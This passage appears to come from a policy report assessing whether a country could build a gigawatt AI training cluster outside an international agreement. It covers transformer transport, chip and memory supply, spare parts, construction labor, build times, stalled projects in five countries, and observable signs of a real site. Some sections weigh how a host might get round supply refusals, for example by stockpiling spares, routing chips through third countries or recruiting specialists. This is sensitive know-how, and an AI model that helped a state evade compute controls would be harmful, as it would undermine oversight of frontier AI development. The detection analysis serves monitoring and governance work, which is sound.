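Transformers are much harder to deliver. A large site takes power from the grid at several hundred kilovolts, and transformers reduce the voltage before the power reaches the buildings. A gigawatt site might use five 300 megavolt-ampere (MVA) units, each with a capacity close to 300 megawatts, so that it could keep running if one failed. Each weighs around 300 tonnes in service and perhaps 200 tonnes once workers have drained its oil and removed its outer fittings.

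Almost no aircraft can carry a load that heavy. In 2009 the Antonov An-225, the largest cargo plane ever built, flew a generator weighing nearly 190 tonnes to a gas power plant in landlocked Armenia. Russian forces destroyed the plane in 2022, and the largest freighters still flying carry 150 tonnes at most.

A transformer bound for eastern Paraguay would probably go by river. The factory tests it, drains its oil, fills the tank with dry gas to keep moisture out and attaches a recorder that logs any shocks. A ship takes it to the River Plate, where a crane moves it onto a barge. The barge travels about 1,900 kilometers up the Paraná, passing through the lock at the Yacyretá dam. At a river port near Ciudad del Este, workers jack the transformer onto a trailer with perhaps twenty axles to spread the weight.

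Hauling a transformer the last 40 kilometers or so to Yguazú, where Crusoe plans its data center, could take several days. Engineers have to check every bridge and culvert, prop up the weak ones, and lift or disconnect power lines that hang too low. At the site, crews slide the transformer onto its foundation, refit the parts, dry it under vacuum, refill it with oil and test it again. This takes several more weeks.

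The Itaipú dam is a good precedent for delivering heavy equipment to eastern Paraguay. Its first turbine wheel, which weighed 300 tonnes, left São Paulo by road in December 1981 and arrived three months later. Later trips took less than a month because the route was ready. Large 500-kilovolt transformers have also reached the substation on the Paraguayan bank. The Paraná River is less dependable than it was. In 2020 and 2021, drought stranded barges there until the dams released extra water.

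Where bridges are too weak to carry a three-phase transformer, developers can replace it with three single-phase units. These cost more and take up more space, but each weighs much less. The builders of Bhutan's Tala dam used single-phase units of 70 MVA, and a gigawatt cluster would need about 15 of those plus a few spares. A country that has built a large dam can almost certainly get a transformer to the same valley.

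Other landlocked hosts have workable routes that depend on their neighbors. Ethiopia would use the port of Djibouti and a long road. Laos would use ports in Thailand or Vietnam. Very large modules for the expansion of Kazakhstan's Tengiz oil field reached the Caspian through Russian-controlled rivers and canals that close in winter.

### Waiting for a transformer

Waiting for transformers is a bigger problem than moving them by road. The IEA puts their average delivery time at two to three years. For large transformers in North America, the average is more than two years, compared with about a year before the pandemic, and some orders take five (Phillips-Robins et al.). Manufacturers build each large transformer to order, so buyers can't take one from stock.

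Unlike a private American developer, a host government could shorten the wait for transformers by taking them from its own substations and accepting a weaker grid elsewhere until replacements arrived. The cluster could also start on part of its power and add transformers as they came. A transformer ordered when the project is approved would nearly always arrive within a five-year build, although it could easily be the last item delivered.

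### The few firms behind the chips

Factories in Taiwan and South Korea make the large majority of the world's advanced chips, according to the IEA. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes NVIDIA's advanced chips. The most advanced production lines rely on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processors.

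Memory is scarce even for buyers in good standing. The IEA cites estimates that current memory production can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, so a gigawatt cluster would use roughly 4 percent of a year's supply. A new chip factory takes about two years to start up. Chipmaking also needs helium, and Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the 2026 war damaged its plants.

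High-speed network parts come from a slightly larger group of suppliers. NVIDIA and Broadcom dominate the switch chips that direct traffic between racks. Chinese firms such as InnoLight are among the biggest makers of optical transceivers, the small plugs that turn electrical signals into light, though many of the lasers inside come from American and Japanese companies. Either China or the United States could therefore disrupt the network of an American-designed cluster by refusing to supply these parts.

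Transformers are much easier to replace. Companies in Europe, Japan, South Korea, China, India and Turkey make large ones, and Russia and Iran have their own manufacturers. If Western firms refused to sell, China could supply a host by itself. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that many critical transformer parts come from China, so a Chinese refusal to sell would also hurt Western manufacturers.

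### Spare parts for a running cluster

Chips fail often enough to matter at this scale. Meta reported in 2024 that one of its training runs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 NVIDIA chips. Faulty chips caused 148 of them and faulty memory on the chips another 72. At that rate, about 9 percent of a cluster's chips would have such a fault in a year, or 39,000 in a cluster of 430,000.

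Many of these faults probably clear after a restart or a repair. If a third of them required a new chip, the cluster would need about 13,000 replacement chips a year, worth around $650 million including their share of the other hardware. It would also need thousands of transceivers, along with pumps, power supplies and coolant filters. Newer, hotter chips could fail more or less often, but operators publish very little about their failure rates.

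A cluster cut off from spare parts would shrink slowly. If it lost 3 percent of its chips a year, it would have 91 percent left after three years, and at 9 percent a year it would have 75 percent. The decline could be faster, because racks hold chips in trays of four and one failure can disable a whole tray until someone moves working parts between trays. An owner who expected to be cut off could buy two or three years of spares in advance. At 13,000 chips a year, this would add 6 to 9 percent to the hardware bill.

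### What a refusal would stop

Only a refusal to supply chips would almost certainly stop a willing host. Most of the other items either have a supplier outside the Western alliance or matter less for training than for serving users.

| Item | If the US and its allies refuse before delivery | If they refuse after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips and memory | Stops the project unless China sells its own chips | Cluster shrinks over several years |
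| Network parts | Long delay and a redesign around Chinese parts | Slow decline, with some spares from China |
| Large transformers | Delay while the host buys elsewhere | One spare unit covers most failures |
| Submarine cable repair | Training continues, but serving users may not | The same |

China's own chips are the main uncertainty. China might sell them to a haven, but its chipmakers already struggle to meet demand at home, and a cluster of less efficient chips would do less computing per gigawatt. If China had joined the agreement too, no other country could fill the gap within five years.

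Landlocked hosts also need a neighbor to let heavy freight through. Paraguay could use Brazil if Argentina closed the river, and Laos could choose between Thailand, Vietnam and China, but Bhutan has only India. A government planning for a blocked route would bring in its transformers early, since they last for decades, and fly in the chips last.

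## Construction workers and operating staff

A gigawatt-scale site needs several thousand construction workers at the peak of building and a few hundred people to run it once it opens. A small country would have to recruit most of the builders from abroad, and almost any country without large clusters of its own would have to recruit some of the engineers from abroad too.

### How many people build a gigawatt site

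The developer Crusoe says 7,000 electricians, construction staff and other tradespeople come to its site in Abilene, Texas, every day, according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*. Amazon's New Carlisle site had about 4,000 workers in a typical week of 2025, with four general contractors working at once, according to a county official cited in Weise and Metz's *At Amazon’s biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI*.

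Meta's *One Year In* (2025) forecast a peak of 5,000 workers at its Louisiana site. After Meta enlarged its plan to 5 GW of IT power, Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* forecast 7,500. Microsoft (2026) reported a peak of over 3,000 workers at the first building of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin.

| Site | Planned size | Construction workers | Operating staff |
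|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | 6,000 to 7,000 a day | about 300 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 2.2 GW | about 4,000 in a typical week | – |
| Richland Parish, Louisiana | 2 GW, later 5 GW | peak of 5,000, later 7,500 | over 500, later about 1,000 |
| Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | first building only | peak of just over 3,000 | about 550 |

The number of workers per megawatt ranges from nearly six at Abilene to under two at New Carlisle, mostly because some developers build everything at once and others build in stages. Peak headcounts also understate how many people a contractor has to find. Microsoft announced in June 2026 that nearly 10,000 people had worked on the Wisconsin building over two years. That is about three times the number there at the peak.

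A rough calculation gives a similar answer. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, assumes five person-years of work per megawatt, or 5,000 for a gigawatt. Over two years, that is an average of 2,500 workers. YazdanPanah (2026), in *The Real Bottleneck for Data Centers Isn't Power, It's People*, models a 64 MW site whose peak workforce is 2.4 times its average. Applying that ratio to the CSIS average gives a peak of about 6,000 for a gigawatt site. YazdanPanah assumes more labor per megawatt than CSIS does, which would put the peak at around 10,000.

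The split by trade is less certain. CSIS allows 1,800 electrician-hours per megawatt, or about 900 person-years for a gigawatt, which is 18 percent of the total. The real share may be higher, since Abilene's electrical contractor, Rosendin, had about 1,800 craft workers there at its peak, more than a quarter of the site's workforce. The electricians' union IBEW says electrical work accounts for 45 to 70 percent of construction costs (Fortune, 2026), but that range probably includes equipment as well as labor.

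### The scarce trades

Electricians are scarce because they take four to five years to train, including about 2,000 hours a year on the job. CSIS adds that AI sites often need electricians with further training in high-density power and liquid cooling. If a host country began training electricians when it approved the project, they would qualify at about the end of a five-year build.

The Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026) reports that 81 percent of American firms with openings for electricians had trouble filling them, as did 76 percent of those with openings for concrete workers. The survey is therefore better evidence of a general shortage of construction workers than of one specific to electricians. But a site can hire and train concrete workers much faster than electricians.

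Pipefitters weld and pressure-test the loops that carry coolant to the chips. Chip factories and battery plants need the same workers, according to a blog post by Classet, which sells hiring software. The post also cites a Bloomberg survey from July 2026 in which data center builders ranked pipefitters second among their labor shortages, after electricians.

Commissioning engineers check that everything works before the chips go live. They test equipment at the factory, inspect it on delivery, start each system separately and then run it under load. Finally, they test the whole building together, usually by cutting the grid supply to see whether the batteries and generators take over. The crews are small and learn their skills mostly by commissioning other large sites.

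These trades do much of their work late in the project, when a delay is hard to make up. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, for fitting out the building, installing racks and connecting the network. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' cost model, a three-month delay costs $178 million for a 100 MW site, or about $1.8 billion for ten such sites (1 GW).

### The builders a small country has

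Iceland had about 18,700 construction workers at the end of 2025, according to FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics*, which republishes OECD data. A peak workforce of 5,000 to 7,000 would equal 27 to 37 percent of that number. Many of Iceland's builders already come from abroad, and Nordic Labour Journal's *Immigrants in Iceland work more but earn less than native-borns* reports that a very high proportion of the country's immigrants work in construction.

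Bhutan's labor force was 390,856 people in late 2025, according to the National Statistics Bureau's *Labour Force Survey Statistics Bulletin Quarter Four, 2025* (2026). If 5 to 10 percent of them work in construction, the country has roughly 20,000 to 39,000 construction workers, and the cluster would need between an eighth and a third of them.

Paraguay has around 200,000 construction workers, and a cluster would need about 3 percent of them. The country also has some experience with huge projects, since about 40,000 Brazilians and Paraguayans worked on the Itaipú dam at the peak of construction. It would have difficulty finding the perhaps 1,800 electricians needed who could work on high-voltage equipment and densely packed racks.

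### How countries import labor

A host country usually imports labor by hiring a foreign contractor to deliver the finished site. The contractor recruits through agencies in countries such as India, Nepal and the Philippines, and the host government issues a block of visas for the project. The contractor builds a camp, flies workers in and sends them home when their part of the job ends. Without a camp, the influx of workers strains even an American county. In New Carlisle, the hotels filled up, and Amazon agreed to pay $7 million for road improvements.

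The Gulf states have organized their economies around employer-sponsored migrant labor. Nearly nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, and their right to stay has traditionally depended on their employer. Qatar has only a few hundred thousand citizens, but about 30,000 migrants built its World Cup stadiums, at least four times the peak workforce of a gigawatt cluster. The system is fast and cheap partly because workers have few rights, and many borrow money to pay recruiters.

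The Barakah nuclear plant in Abu Dhabi is the closest precedent for a complex site. A South Korean consortium led by the state utility KEPCO won the contract in 2009 and built four reactors totaling 5.6 GW. Roughly 18,000 people worked there at the peak. Probably only a couple of thousand were Korean, and most of the rest came from South and Southeast Asia.

Imported workers built the Barakah nuclear plant, but preparing the operating staff delayed its start. The first reactor was essentially complete in early 2018 but wasn't fueled until early 2020. Officials said the operators needed more time to train and to satisfy the regulator. An AI cluster needs no nuclear license, so any staffing delay should be much shorter, but a host country could still make the mistake of planning construction more carefully than staffing.

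Most of the workforce on a large construction project can be local even when the contractors are foreign. The French utility EDF led construction of the Nam Theun 2 dam in Laos, and Thai and Japanese firms did the civil works. Around 8,000 people worked there at the peak, most of them Lao, while foreigners filled the management and specialist jobs. Dams need much more digging and concrete than data centers do, so a cluster would offer fewer jobs to untrained local workers.

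Iceland also brought in foreign workers to build its largest smelter. The Italian contractor Impregilo built the dams that power it with a mostly foreign crew of over a thousand, and the American firm Bechtel built the smelter mainly with workers from Poland. Even Texas draws workers from other states. Rosendin's workers in the west of the state came from 37 states.

Wages are a small part of the cost. At American-style pay of $150,000 per person-year, 5,000 person-years cost $750 million, about 2 percent of Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Tripling the pay would add $1.5 billion, much less than the roughly $5.4 billion that a year's delay costs.

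### What factories can take off the site

Prefabrication moves some of the work to places where skilled labor is easier to find. A factory can mount transformers, switchgear and backup batteries on a steel frame, wire them together and test them, so crews on site only have to set the frame down and connect it. Pumps and heat exchangers can arrive the same way. Racks can come with chips installed and coolant connections tested for leaks.

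At Abilene, a Rosendin subsidiary supplied about 60 percent of the electrical infrastructure as prefabricated modules, and Rosendin still needed some 1,800 craft workers on the site. The Abilene workforce figures already include the savings from prefabrication and would probably have been considerably higher without it.

Even with prefabricated modules, workers have to do the earthworks, lay the foundations, build the high-voltage substation and run the cabling between racks. They also have to join and flush the cooling pipes and test the complete system. Modules also make the site more dependent on their suppliers. A host that buys its power rooms from an American factory needs fewer electricians, but if the factory stops deliveries, the host can't make up for it by hiring electricians elsewhere. Chinese firms, including Huawei, also sell prefabricated data center equipment.

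### Running the site

The operating staff is small for such an expensive site. Microsoft has nearly 550 full-time employees at its first Wisconsin building and expects about 800 once the second opens in 2028. The state agency expects around 1,000 employees at Meta's 5 GW campus, so staff numbers grow much more slowly than power capacity.

A site runs 168 hours a week, so each post that is always staffed needs more than four people working 40-hour weeks. If 400 of 550 employees work in shifts, fewer than 100 of them are on duty at a time. Electricians monitor the substation, switchgear and batteries. Cooling technicians maintain pumps and filters, test the coolant's chemistry and check for leaks. Other staff replace failed chips and transceivers or guard the site.

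Most of these jobs exist in any large factory or power station, and a host country could train people for them in a year or two, starting with the electricians it already has. Keeping a training run going on hundreds of thousands of chips is much harder to learn.

At the per-chip interruption rate of Meta's 2024 run, a single run on 430,000 chips would stop about 200 times a day, or once every seven minutes. If each restart took ten minutes, the run would make little progress. Software therefore has to find the faulty chip, swap in a spare and resume from a recent save with almost no delay. Meta's engineers had automated most of this, and their run needed significant manual work only three times.

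Some faults are harder to detect, such as when a chip returns wrong numbers without reporting an error, or runs slightly slowly and holds up the rest. These problems may be too rare to notice on a thousand chips but constant on several hundred thousand, so engineers learn to deal with them only at companies that own very large clusters. There are perhaps a dozen such companies, nearly all American or Chinese. A host country would need a few dozen to a few hundred of these engineers, some of whom could work remotely as long as the data links held.

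### Who runs data centers outside the United States

Most countries already rely on foreign companies for much of this work. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected public reports on 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. They tried to identify each project's operator, the company that ran the site or sold cloud services from it.

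| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

A government can often give orders to its own companies abroad, so an American operator gives Washington some legal power over the site. Richardson and colleagues estimate that American jurisdiction could reach about 76 percent of the world's computing, made up of the 54 percent located in the United States and 48 percent of the rest. Every AI project that named its chips used American designs.

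The numbers are rough. The operator is unknown for over a third of the investment, and Richardson and colleagues warn that Chinese projects are probably missing. They also treated a list of well-known cloud companies as operators by default before checking each case by hand, which may have made American operators easier to identify than local ones. The data predates most gigawatt plans. Still, American companies account for about three quarters of the investment with a known operator, and errors would have to be very large to make local operators the norm.

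About 12 percent of the projects reported a serious setback, such as a delay or cancellation. The most common causes were political and regulatory trouble and a shortage of resources, including talent, money, energy and chips. The count doesn't separate talent from the other resources, so it can't show how often staffing alone stopped a project.

### Whether money is enough

Phillips-Robins and colleagues give the best evidence that a developer can buy the labor it needs. They find that differences in labor and land costs between countries have little effect on a project's value, because computing equipment makes up most of the cost and is priced similarly everywhere. CSIS agrees that labor is a small share of the cost, but warns that a shortage of skilled workers can still delay projects and leave capital idle in the short run.

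The wage argument holds only if workers are free to come, and governments sometimes stop them. For about three months in 2018, the Philippines banned new workers from going to Kuwait after a Filipina maid was murdered there. In October 2022 the United States began requiring its citizens to get a license before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, and American engineers began leaving those factories within days. Workers may also choose to leave. Some foreign staff left the Gulf during the 2026 war, and many Russian specialists left Russia after 2022.

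The largest withdrawal of foreign experts on record was probably in 1960, when the Soviet Union recalled about 1,400 from China within weeks. They left many industrial projects half-finished, and some stalled for years. The recall delayed China's nuclear program but did not stop it, and China tested a weapon four years later. China had thousands of its own engineers to take over, whereas Bhutan or Paraguay would not.

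A host country depends on foreign governments more for some jobs than for others. Dozens of countries send out construction workers, so no single government could keep a site from finding electricians and pipefitters if the pay was good. There are far fewer field engineers from the chip maker and people who have run very large clusters, and two governments have authority over most of them. If the United States and its allies refused to help, Chinese contractors could build the site and Chinese engineers could probably run it, most easily on Chinese chips.

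If China also refused, a haven would have to recruit specialists one by one. Paying 200 of them $1 million a year each would cost $200 million, a little over 2 percent of the annual cost of a gigawatt site. Some would accept, but they might face prosecution at home, so the offer would have to be good enough for people who might not be able to go back.

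## How long a site takes and how many announced sites get built

A country can meet every physical condition for a cluster and still lose the project to one that is ready sooner. Time to power measures how soon a country is ready, in months from project approval to the first running chips. Developers also announce far more sites than they build, so announced gigawatt plans are a poor guide to where gigawatt clusters will be.

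### Time to power in ten countries

In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment estimated the time to power for a 100 MW AI site in ten countries. They count from when a project has its main permits and a settled source of power to when the first chips run. They allow another year to fill the site.

| Country | Months to first chips | Months to the full 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
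| United Arab Emirates | about 22 | about 34 |
| United States | 24 | 36 |
| Australia, Canada, Finland, France, India | roughly 24 to 36 | roughly 36 to 48 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 46 |
| South Korea | 40 | 52 |
| Germany | 42 | 54 |

Each estimate averages two routes, one in which the developer runs small gas turbines or engines until a grid line arrives and one in which it waits for the grid. The U.S. estimate starts from 20 sites in Epoch AI's database, where the first phase took an average of 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with grid power. It raises these to 18 and 30 months because connection queues are getting longer and Epoch may have picked unusually fast projects.

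The evidence is thinner outside the United States. The 39-month figure for India's grid rests mainly on two sites built by one company, Colt. The Emirati estimate depends heavily on a single campus still under construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report moderate to low confidence in the non-US figures, though they think the order of the countries is meaningful.

In their model, a one-year delay costs an American site $543 million, about 5.5 percent of its lifetime value, while doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million. Most of the loss from delay seems to come from discounting. The site is worth about $10 billion, and at the model's discount rate of 6 percent a year, receiving that value a year later reduces it by about $566 million. The estimate therefore probably leaves out what a developer loses when a rival releases a better model first. A government hosting a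 forbidden training run might also care much more about the lost year than about the money.

### What the model leaves out

The main limitation is that the modeled site is 100 MW, a tenth the size of a gigawatt cluster. Most costs grow in proportion to computing capacity, but the time needed to get power grows less predictably. Paraguay's utility has 464 MW left to sell, so it could connect a 100 MW site without building a power plant, but a gigawatt cluster would have to wait for new plants or imports. A 100 MW site in Germany would take four and a half years to fill, which leaves little room within a five-year limit for one ten times larger.

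The base case also leaves out the 2026 war with Iran, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues tested separately in two scenarios. With a six-month delay, slightly higher construction costs and war insurance, an Emirati site is worth 1.7 percent less than an American one. With a one-year delay and even higher costs, it is worth 7.8 percent less, and the UAE falls from first place to sixth.

A third problem is that build times depend on when counting starts. Colt needed six years to open a site in Mumbai after buying the land, but in the model its Indian projects take about three and a half years. A haven starting from nothing would also have to find a site, negotiate a power supply and order equipment. Large grid connections can take longer still. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a planned 720 MW site in Northumberland, England, which should start running in 2030 and reach full size in 2036.

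### How fast Americans have built a gigawatt

No site outside the United States is known to have reached a gigawatt, so American sites are the only evidence of how long a gigawatt site takes to build. Epoch AI dates the start of construction from visible land clearing or permits. It counts a site as a gigawatt site once its total power capacity, including cooling, reaches 1 GW.

Epoch's dates and power estimates give these approximate times:

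| Site | First phase running | Gigawatt of facility power |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | within a year | under two years |
| Abilene, Texas | 13 to 16 months | about two and a half years |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | within 18 months (nearly 500 MW) | between two and three years |

The dates are uncertain by several months. Epoch gets high-resolution satellite images only occasionally, so a site may already be at 1.2 or 1.5 GW by the time new evidence shows that it has passed 1 GW. Companies also define "operational" differently, with some counting from the first power draw and others from the first working cluster.

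These builders also got their permits quickly. Texas approved the Abilene site's first gas turbines eleven days after the application, and Indiana handled construction and air permits at the same time. A haven's government could issue permits as quickly, but a country that has to import nearly everything probably couldn't build a gigawatt site in much less than two to three years from the day crews clear the land.

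### How many large proposals go ahead

Uptime Institute tracks 377 proposals for data center campuses above 100 MW, going back to early 2021. In January 2026 it reported the status of the 250 proposals from 2021 to 2024.

| Status in January 2026 | Share | Number (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Early phases running | 12% | 30 |
| In planning or development | 37% | 92 |
| Uncertain, delayed or stalled | 48% | 120 |
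| Canceled | 3% | 8 |

The 12 percent looks worse than it is because about 70 percent of the proposed power dates from 2024, so many projects had had little more than a year to get started. The half that had stalled, been delayed or been cancelled is a more useful figure. It may be too low for gigawatt projects, since a campus counts as running once its first phase opens, however small.

Uptime doesn't break these results down by region, but it reports that proposals outside North America averaged about 390 MW in 2021 to 2024 and about 690 MW in 2025. Gigawatt announcements are therefore no longer unusual. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that, according to industry insiders, two-thirds of data center power requests "vanish" when developers have to pay.

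Five countries outside the Gulf that have announced projects of about this size show how wide the gap can be.

### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan has the most construction under way toward a single gigawatt site. Its Data Center Valley is at Ekibastuz, a northern coal town with two large power stations, GRES-1 and GRES-2. In April 2026 the government said that 300 MW was available at first and the site would grow to one gigawatt, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan in Talks With Global Tech Giants for Data Center Valley* (2026).

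By November, builders were laying foundations for a 68 MW data center and had finished 70 percent of the excavation for a 164 MW one belonging to the cloud start-up Firebird AI. Trend's *Kazakhstan signs data center deals with Gaw Capital, Boosteroid, Firebird* gives opening dates in the second and third quarters of 2027. A third building of 72 MW would bring the first phase to 304 MW by the end of that year. Three companies have signed preliminary agreements for another 480 MW.

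The official date for the full gigawatt at Ekibastuz is 2029, but the regional governor expects the later buildings to open one after another between 2029 and 2033, according to Zakon's *Как в Экибастузе создают крупнейший цифровой кластер*. His schedule is easier to believe because the 215 MW substation Kazakhstan has bought is too small even for the first phase, and the plan for connecting the site to outside power still needs approval. Just over 300 people work there, while a gigawatt site needs several thousand at its peak.

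The expected investment is also too small to build a gigawatt cluster. Kazakhstan's government first sought about $30 billion, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of the cost per gigawatt of facility power. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan builds $5 billion AI data center hub in Ekibastuz* puts the expected investment at about $5 billion, enough for a large regional data center of roughly 170 MW.

### Norway

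Norway's best-known project is a site in Narvik that the British cloud company Nscale, the Norwegian industrial group Aker and OpenAI announced in July 2025. They planned a 230 MW site that could grow to 520 MW, with 100,000 NVIDIA chips by the end of 2026. The schedule has slipped. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* reports that Microsoft will rent more than 30,000 chips there from 2027, and that OpenAI will get its share of the computing through Microsoft.

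The contractor Hent has signed contracts for three buildings with a total capacity of 100 MW. It has started work and expects to finish in 2027 (Fenstad, *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, 2026). Thirty thousand of NVIDIA's Rubin chips would draw roughly 80 to 95 MW, which is within that capacity. Nscale has already secured contracts to supply the site with hydropower at 3 to 4 US cents per kilowatt-hour (Infobae, *Cómo un remoto pueblo del Ártico se transformó en epicentro mundial*, 2026).

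Nscale's gigawatt plan is for a different site, at Hemnes, farther south on the same coast. Nscale has applied for the power but has not been granted it. *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (Valle, 2026) says the queue is already full, so other applicants would have to drop out before Nscale could get the power. Infobae, citing the national grid operator, reports that Norway's whole power surplus is about a gigawatt, so this site would use all of it.

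Another Norwegian company, Fossefall, has broken ground on its first AI data center. Its goal is also one gigawatt, but that is the total for sites across the Nordic countries, according to Sævold (2026) in *Norsk utfordrer vil bygge datasentre*.

### Malaysia

Malaysia builds more data centers than the other four, but its gigawatt projects are still only plans. The generating arm of TNB, the national utility, has signed two memoranda of understanding, which commit the parties to study a project together. One, with the Singaporean developer DayOne, covers up to 1.5 GW of on-site power in Selangor, possibly with batteries (Telecompaper's *DayOne and TNB explore 1.5 GW on-site power supply*). The other, which the Malaysian company Citaglobal announced in November 2026, covers up to 1.3 GW of off-grid power for an AI park at Gebeng on the east coast (The Star's *Citaglobal, TNB Genco team up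 for TIZA AI data centre park* (2026)).

The projects with firm contracts are much smaller. A joint venture of Telekom Malaysia and Singtel has a multi-year supply contract for 280 MW in Johor, next to Singapore (Chee 2026, *TM Secures 280 MW Power Supply For Johor Data Centre*). The operator STT GDC has raised up to $1.37 billion for a Johor campus with 166 MW of IT power (The Independent Singapore, *STT GDC secures US$1.37 billion green financing for Johor data centre campus*). By July 2026 a government task force had approved 27 projects, with one running and the rest under construction (*27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia*).

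Malaysia's grid is large enough for a gigawatt customer. The energy ministry expects demand of 22.5 GW in 2027, and data centers will already account for 11 percent of it. The two gigawatt projects would need new power plants, and the wait for turbines is long.

Getting chips may be the harder problem. Washington has blacklisted some companies in Southeast Asia because it suspects that NVIDIA chips reach China through the region, and Malaysia has promised to tell data center operators not to serve those companies, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*. If the United States tightens its rules further, Malaysia could be left with powered buildings but no chips to put in them.

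### Argentina

In October 2025, OpenAI and the Argentine company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for a site of up to 500 MW in Patagonia that would cost up to $25 billion. A Polish developer, Green Capital, has since proposed a 300 MW site in the province of Chubut that could grow to 3 GW on wind and solar power. La Opinión's *La Argentina en la carrera global por los centros de datos* finds little verifiable progress on any of the Patagonian projects.

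To power the project, Sur Energy signed a memorandum with Central Puerto, which runs the 1,440 MW Piedra del Águila dam, and its supply plan also includes the wind and solar company Genneia (LM Neuquén's *¿Por qué Patagonia se convierte en el nuevo epicentro de la IA?*). Seven months after the announcement, nobody had applied to put the project under Argentina's incentive scheme for large investments, according to Perfil's *Sin rastros de Stargate*. In September 2026 it still had no confirmed site, and TechRadar's *OpenAI targets Argentina's freezing Patagonia* adds that the region lacks the data links a modern data center needs.

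The site still needs someone willing to pay for it. OpenAI would buy computing from the site but not invest in it. A bill with larger tax breaks passed the lower house in June but is stuck in the Senate, and some investors may wait for the 2027 presidential election. Pampa Energía, which wants to host a separate 500 MW data center beside one of its gas plants, says interested investors first want a pilot of 20 to 40 MW. Formosa Deportiva's *Centros de datos a hiperescala*, a Spanish version of a Reuters report, also notes that Argentina has only small data centers today.

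### Kenya

In May 2024, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion data center at Olkaria, Kenya's main geothermal field. It was to open with 100 MW and eventually reach a gigawatt, but construction had not started two years later. In September 2026, *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) still described it as Microsoft's most stalled African project.

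President William Ruto blames a lack of electricity for the problems with Microsoft's planned data center in Kenya. He said the full project would take a third of the country's installed capacity, and that Kenya would have to cut off half the country to run it (Semafor, *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center*, 2026). He is roughly right if the full site draws a gigawatt, which is 41 percent of Kenya's record peak demand of 2,444 MW (Thubron, *Microsoft's $1 billion Kenya AI data center*). Kenyans already use the 950 MW or so that the Olkaria plants generate.

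But the first phase needed power equal to only 4 percent of peak demand, so a general shortage of power doesn't explain why it never started. The cause was probably money. Microsoft and G42 wanted the Kenyan government to guarantee yearly payments for a set amount of computing, and the treasury refused, according to Benin Web TV's *Kenya : le méga Data Center de Microsoft et G42*. Ruto also had a reason to stress electricity, because he was promoting a $38 billion program of energy and other projects. A senior official says the talks continue.

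Geothermal power would be slow to fill the gap. Kenya's state generator, KenGen, has just rebuilt its oldest plant at Olkaria, raising its output from 45 to 63 MW (The Rio Times' *Kenya’s Oldest Geothermal Plant Is Rebuilt* (2026)). Adding a gigawatt would take more than fifty such increases. A Greek company has proposed a $1.5 billion AI data center in Mombasa that would run without the grid (Whitehead (2026), in *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*), but at Epoch's cost per gigawatt, that would pay for only about 50 MW.

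### Signs of a real project

Announcing a site costs almost nothing, so the best evidence that it will be built is a commitment that somebody would lose money on if the project stopped. Examples are a signed power supply contract, orders for transformers and turbines, visible construction, chips with an export license, and a tenant who has agreed to pay.

| Project | Power supply | Construction | Tenant |
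|---|---|---|---|
| Ekibastuz, Kazakhstan | Source chosen, connection awaiting approval | Under way on 232 MW | First 215 MW reserved |
| Narvik, Norway | Contracts signed | Under way on 100 MW | Microsoft, from 2027 |
| Hemnes, Norway | In the queue | None reported | None named |
| Selangor and Gebeng, Malaysia | Memoranda only | None reported | None named |
| Patagonia (OpenAI), Argentina | Memorandum with a dam operator | None | OpenAI, by letter of intent |
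| Olkaria, Kenya | None | None | Talks stuck on guarantees |

No project in the table has a signed supply agreement for a full gigawatt. Where construction has started, it covers between a tenth and a quarter of a gigawatt.

Equipment orders are the earliest useful sign, because large transformers take two to three years to arrive and heavy-duty turbines take longer. A project that promises a gigawatt for 2029 and has ordered neither by the end of 2026 will almost certainly be late, unless its government takes the equipment from somewhere else. Orders are the hardest sign to check from outside because buyers rarely publish them, though Kazakhstan's substation is an exception.

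Construction is much easier to check because it is visible in satellite images. A building alone can mislead, though, since a developer may put up a shell in the hope of attracting a tenant. A famous partner is even weaker evidence. Microsoft's partnership was not enough to get Olkaria built. When OpenAI stepped back as Narvik's direct customer, another company wanted the same power and buildings, so the project kept going.

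Export licenses and tenants would reveal less about a haven. Washington wouldn't license chips for a site it was trying to prevent, so the sign to watch for would be a large shipment of Chinese chips, or of American chips through a third country. A government or a single developer might also pay for the whole site and need no tenant. Power equipment and construction would still reveal the site, probably a year or more before the first chips ran, or less if the builders worked as fast as those at Colossus 2.

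## Whether the gigawatt must stand in one place

The analysis so far applies to a cluster on a single site, but developers can split a training run across several. A country that can't supply a gigawatt at one point might supply 200 MW at each of five, and the data links between the sites cost little. But splitting helps small countries only to a limited extent, because the run still needs a gigawatt in total.

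### Why training favors closeness

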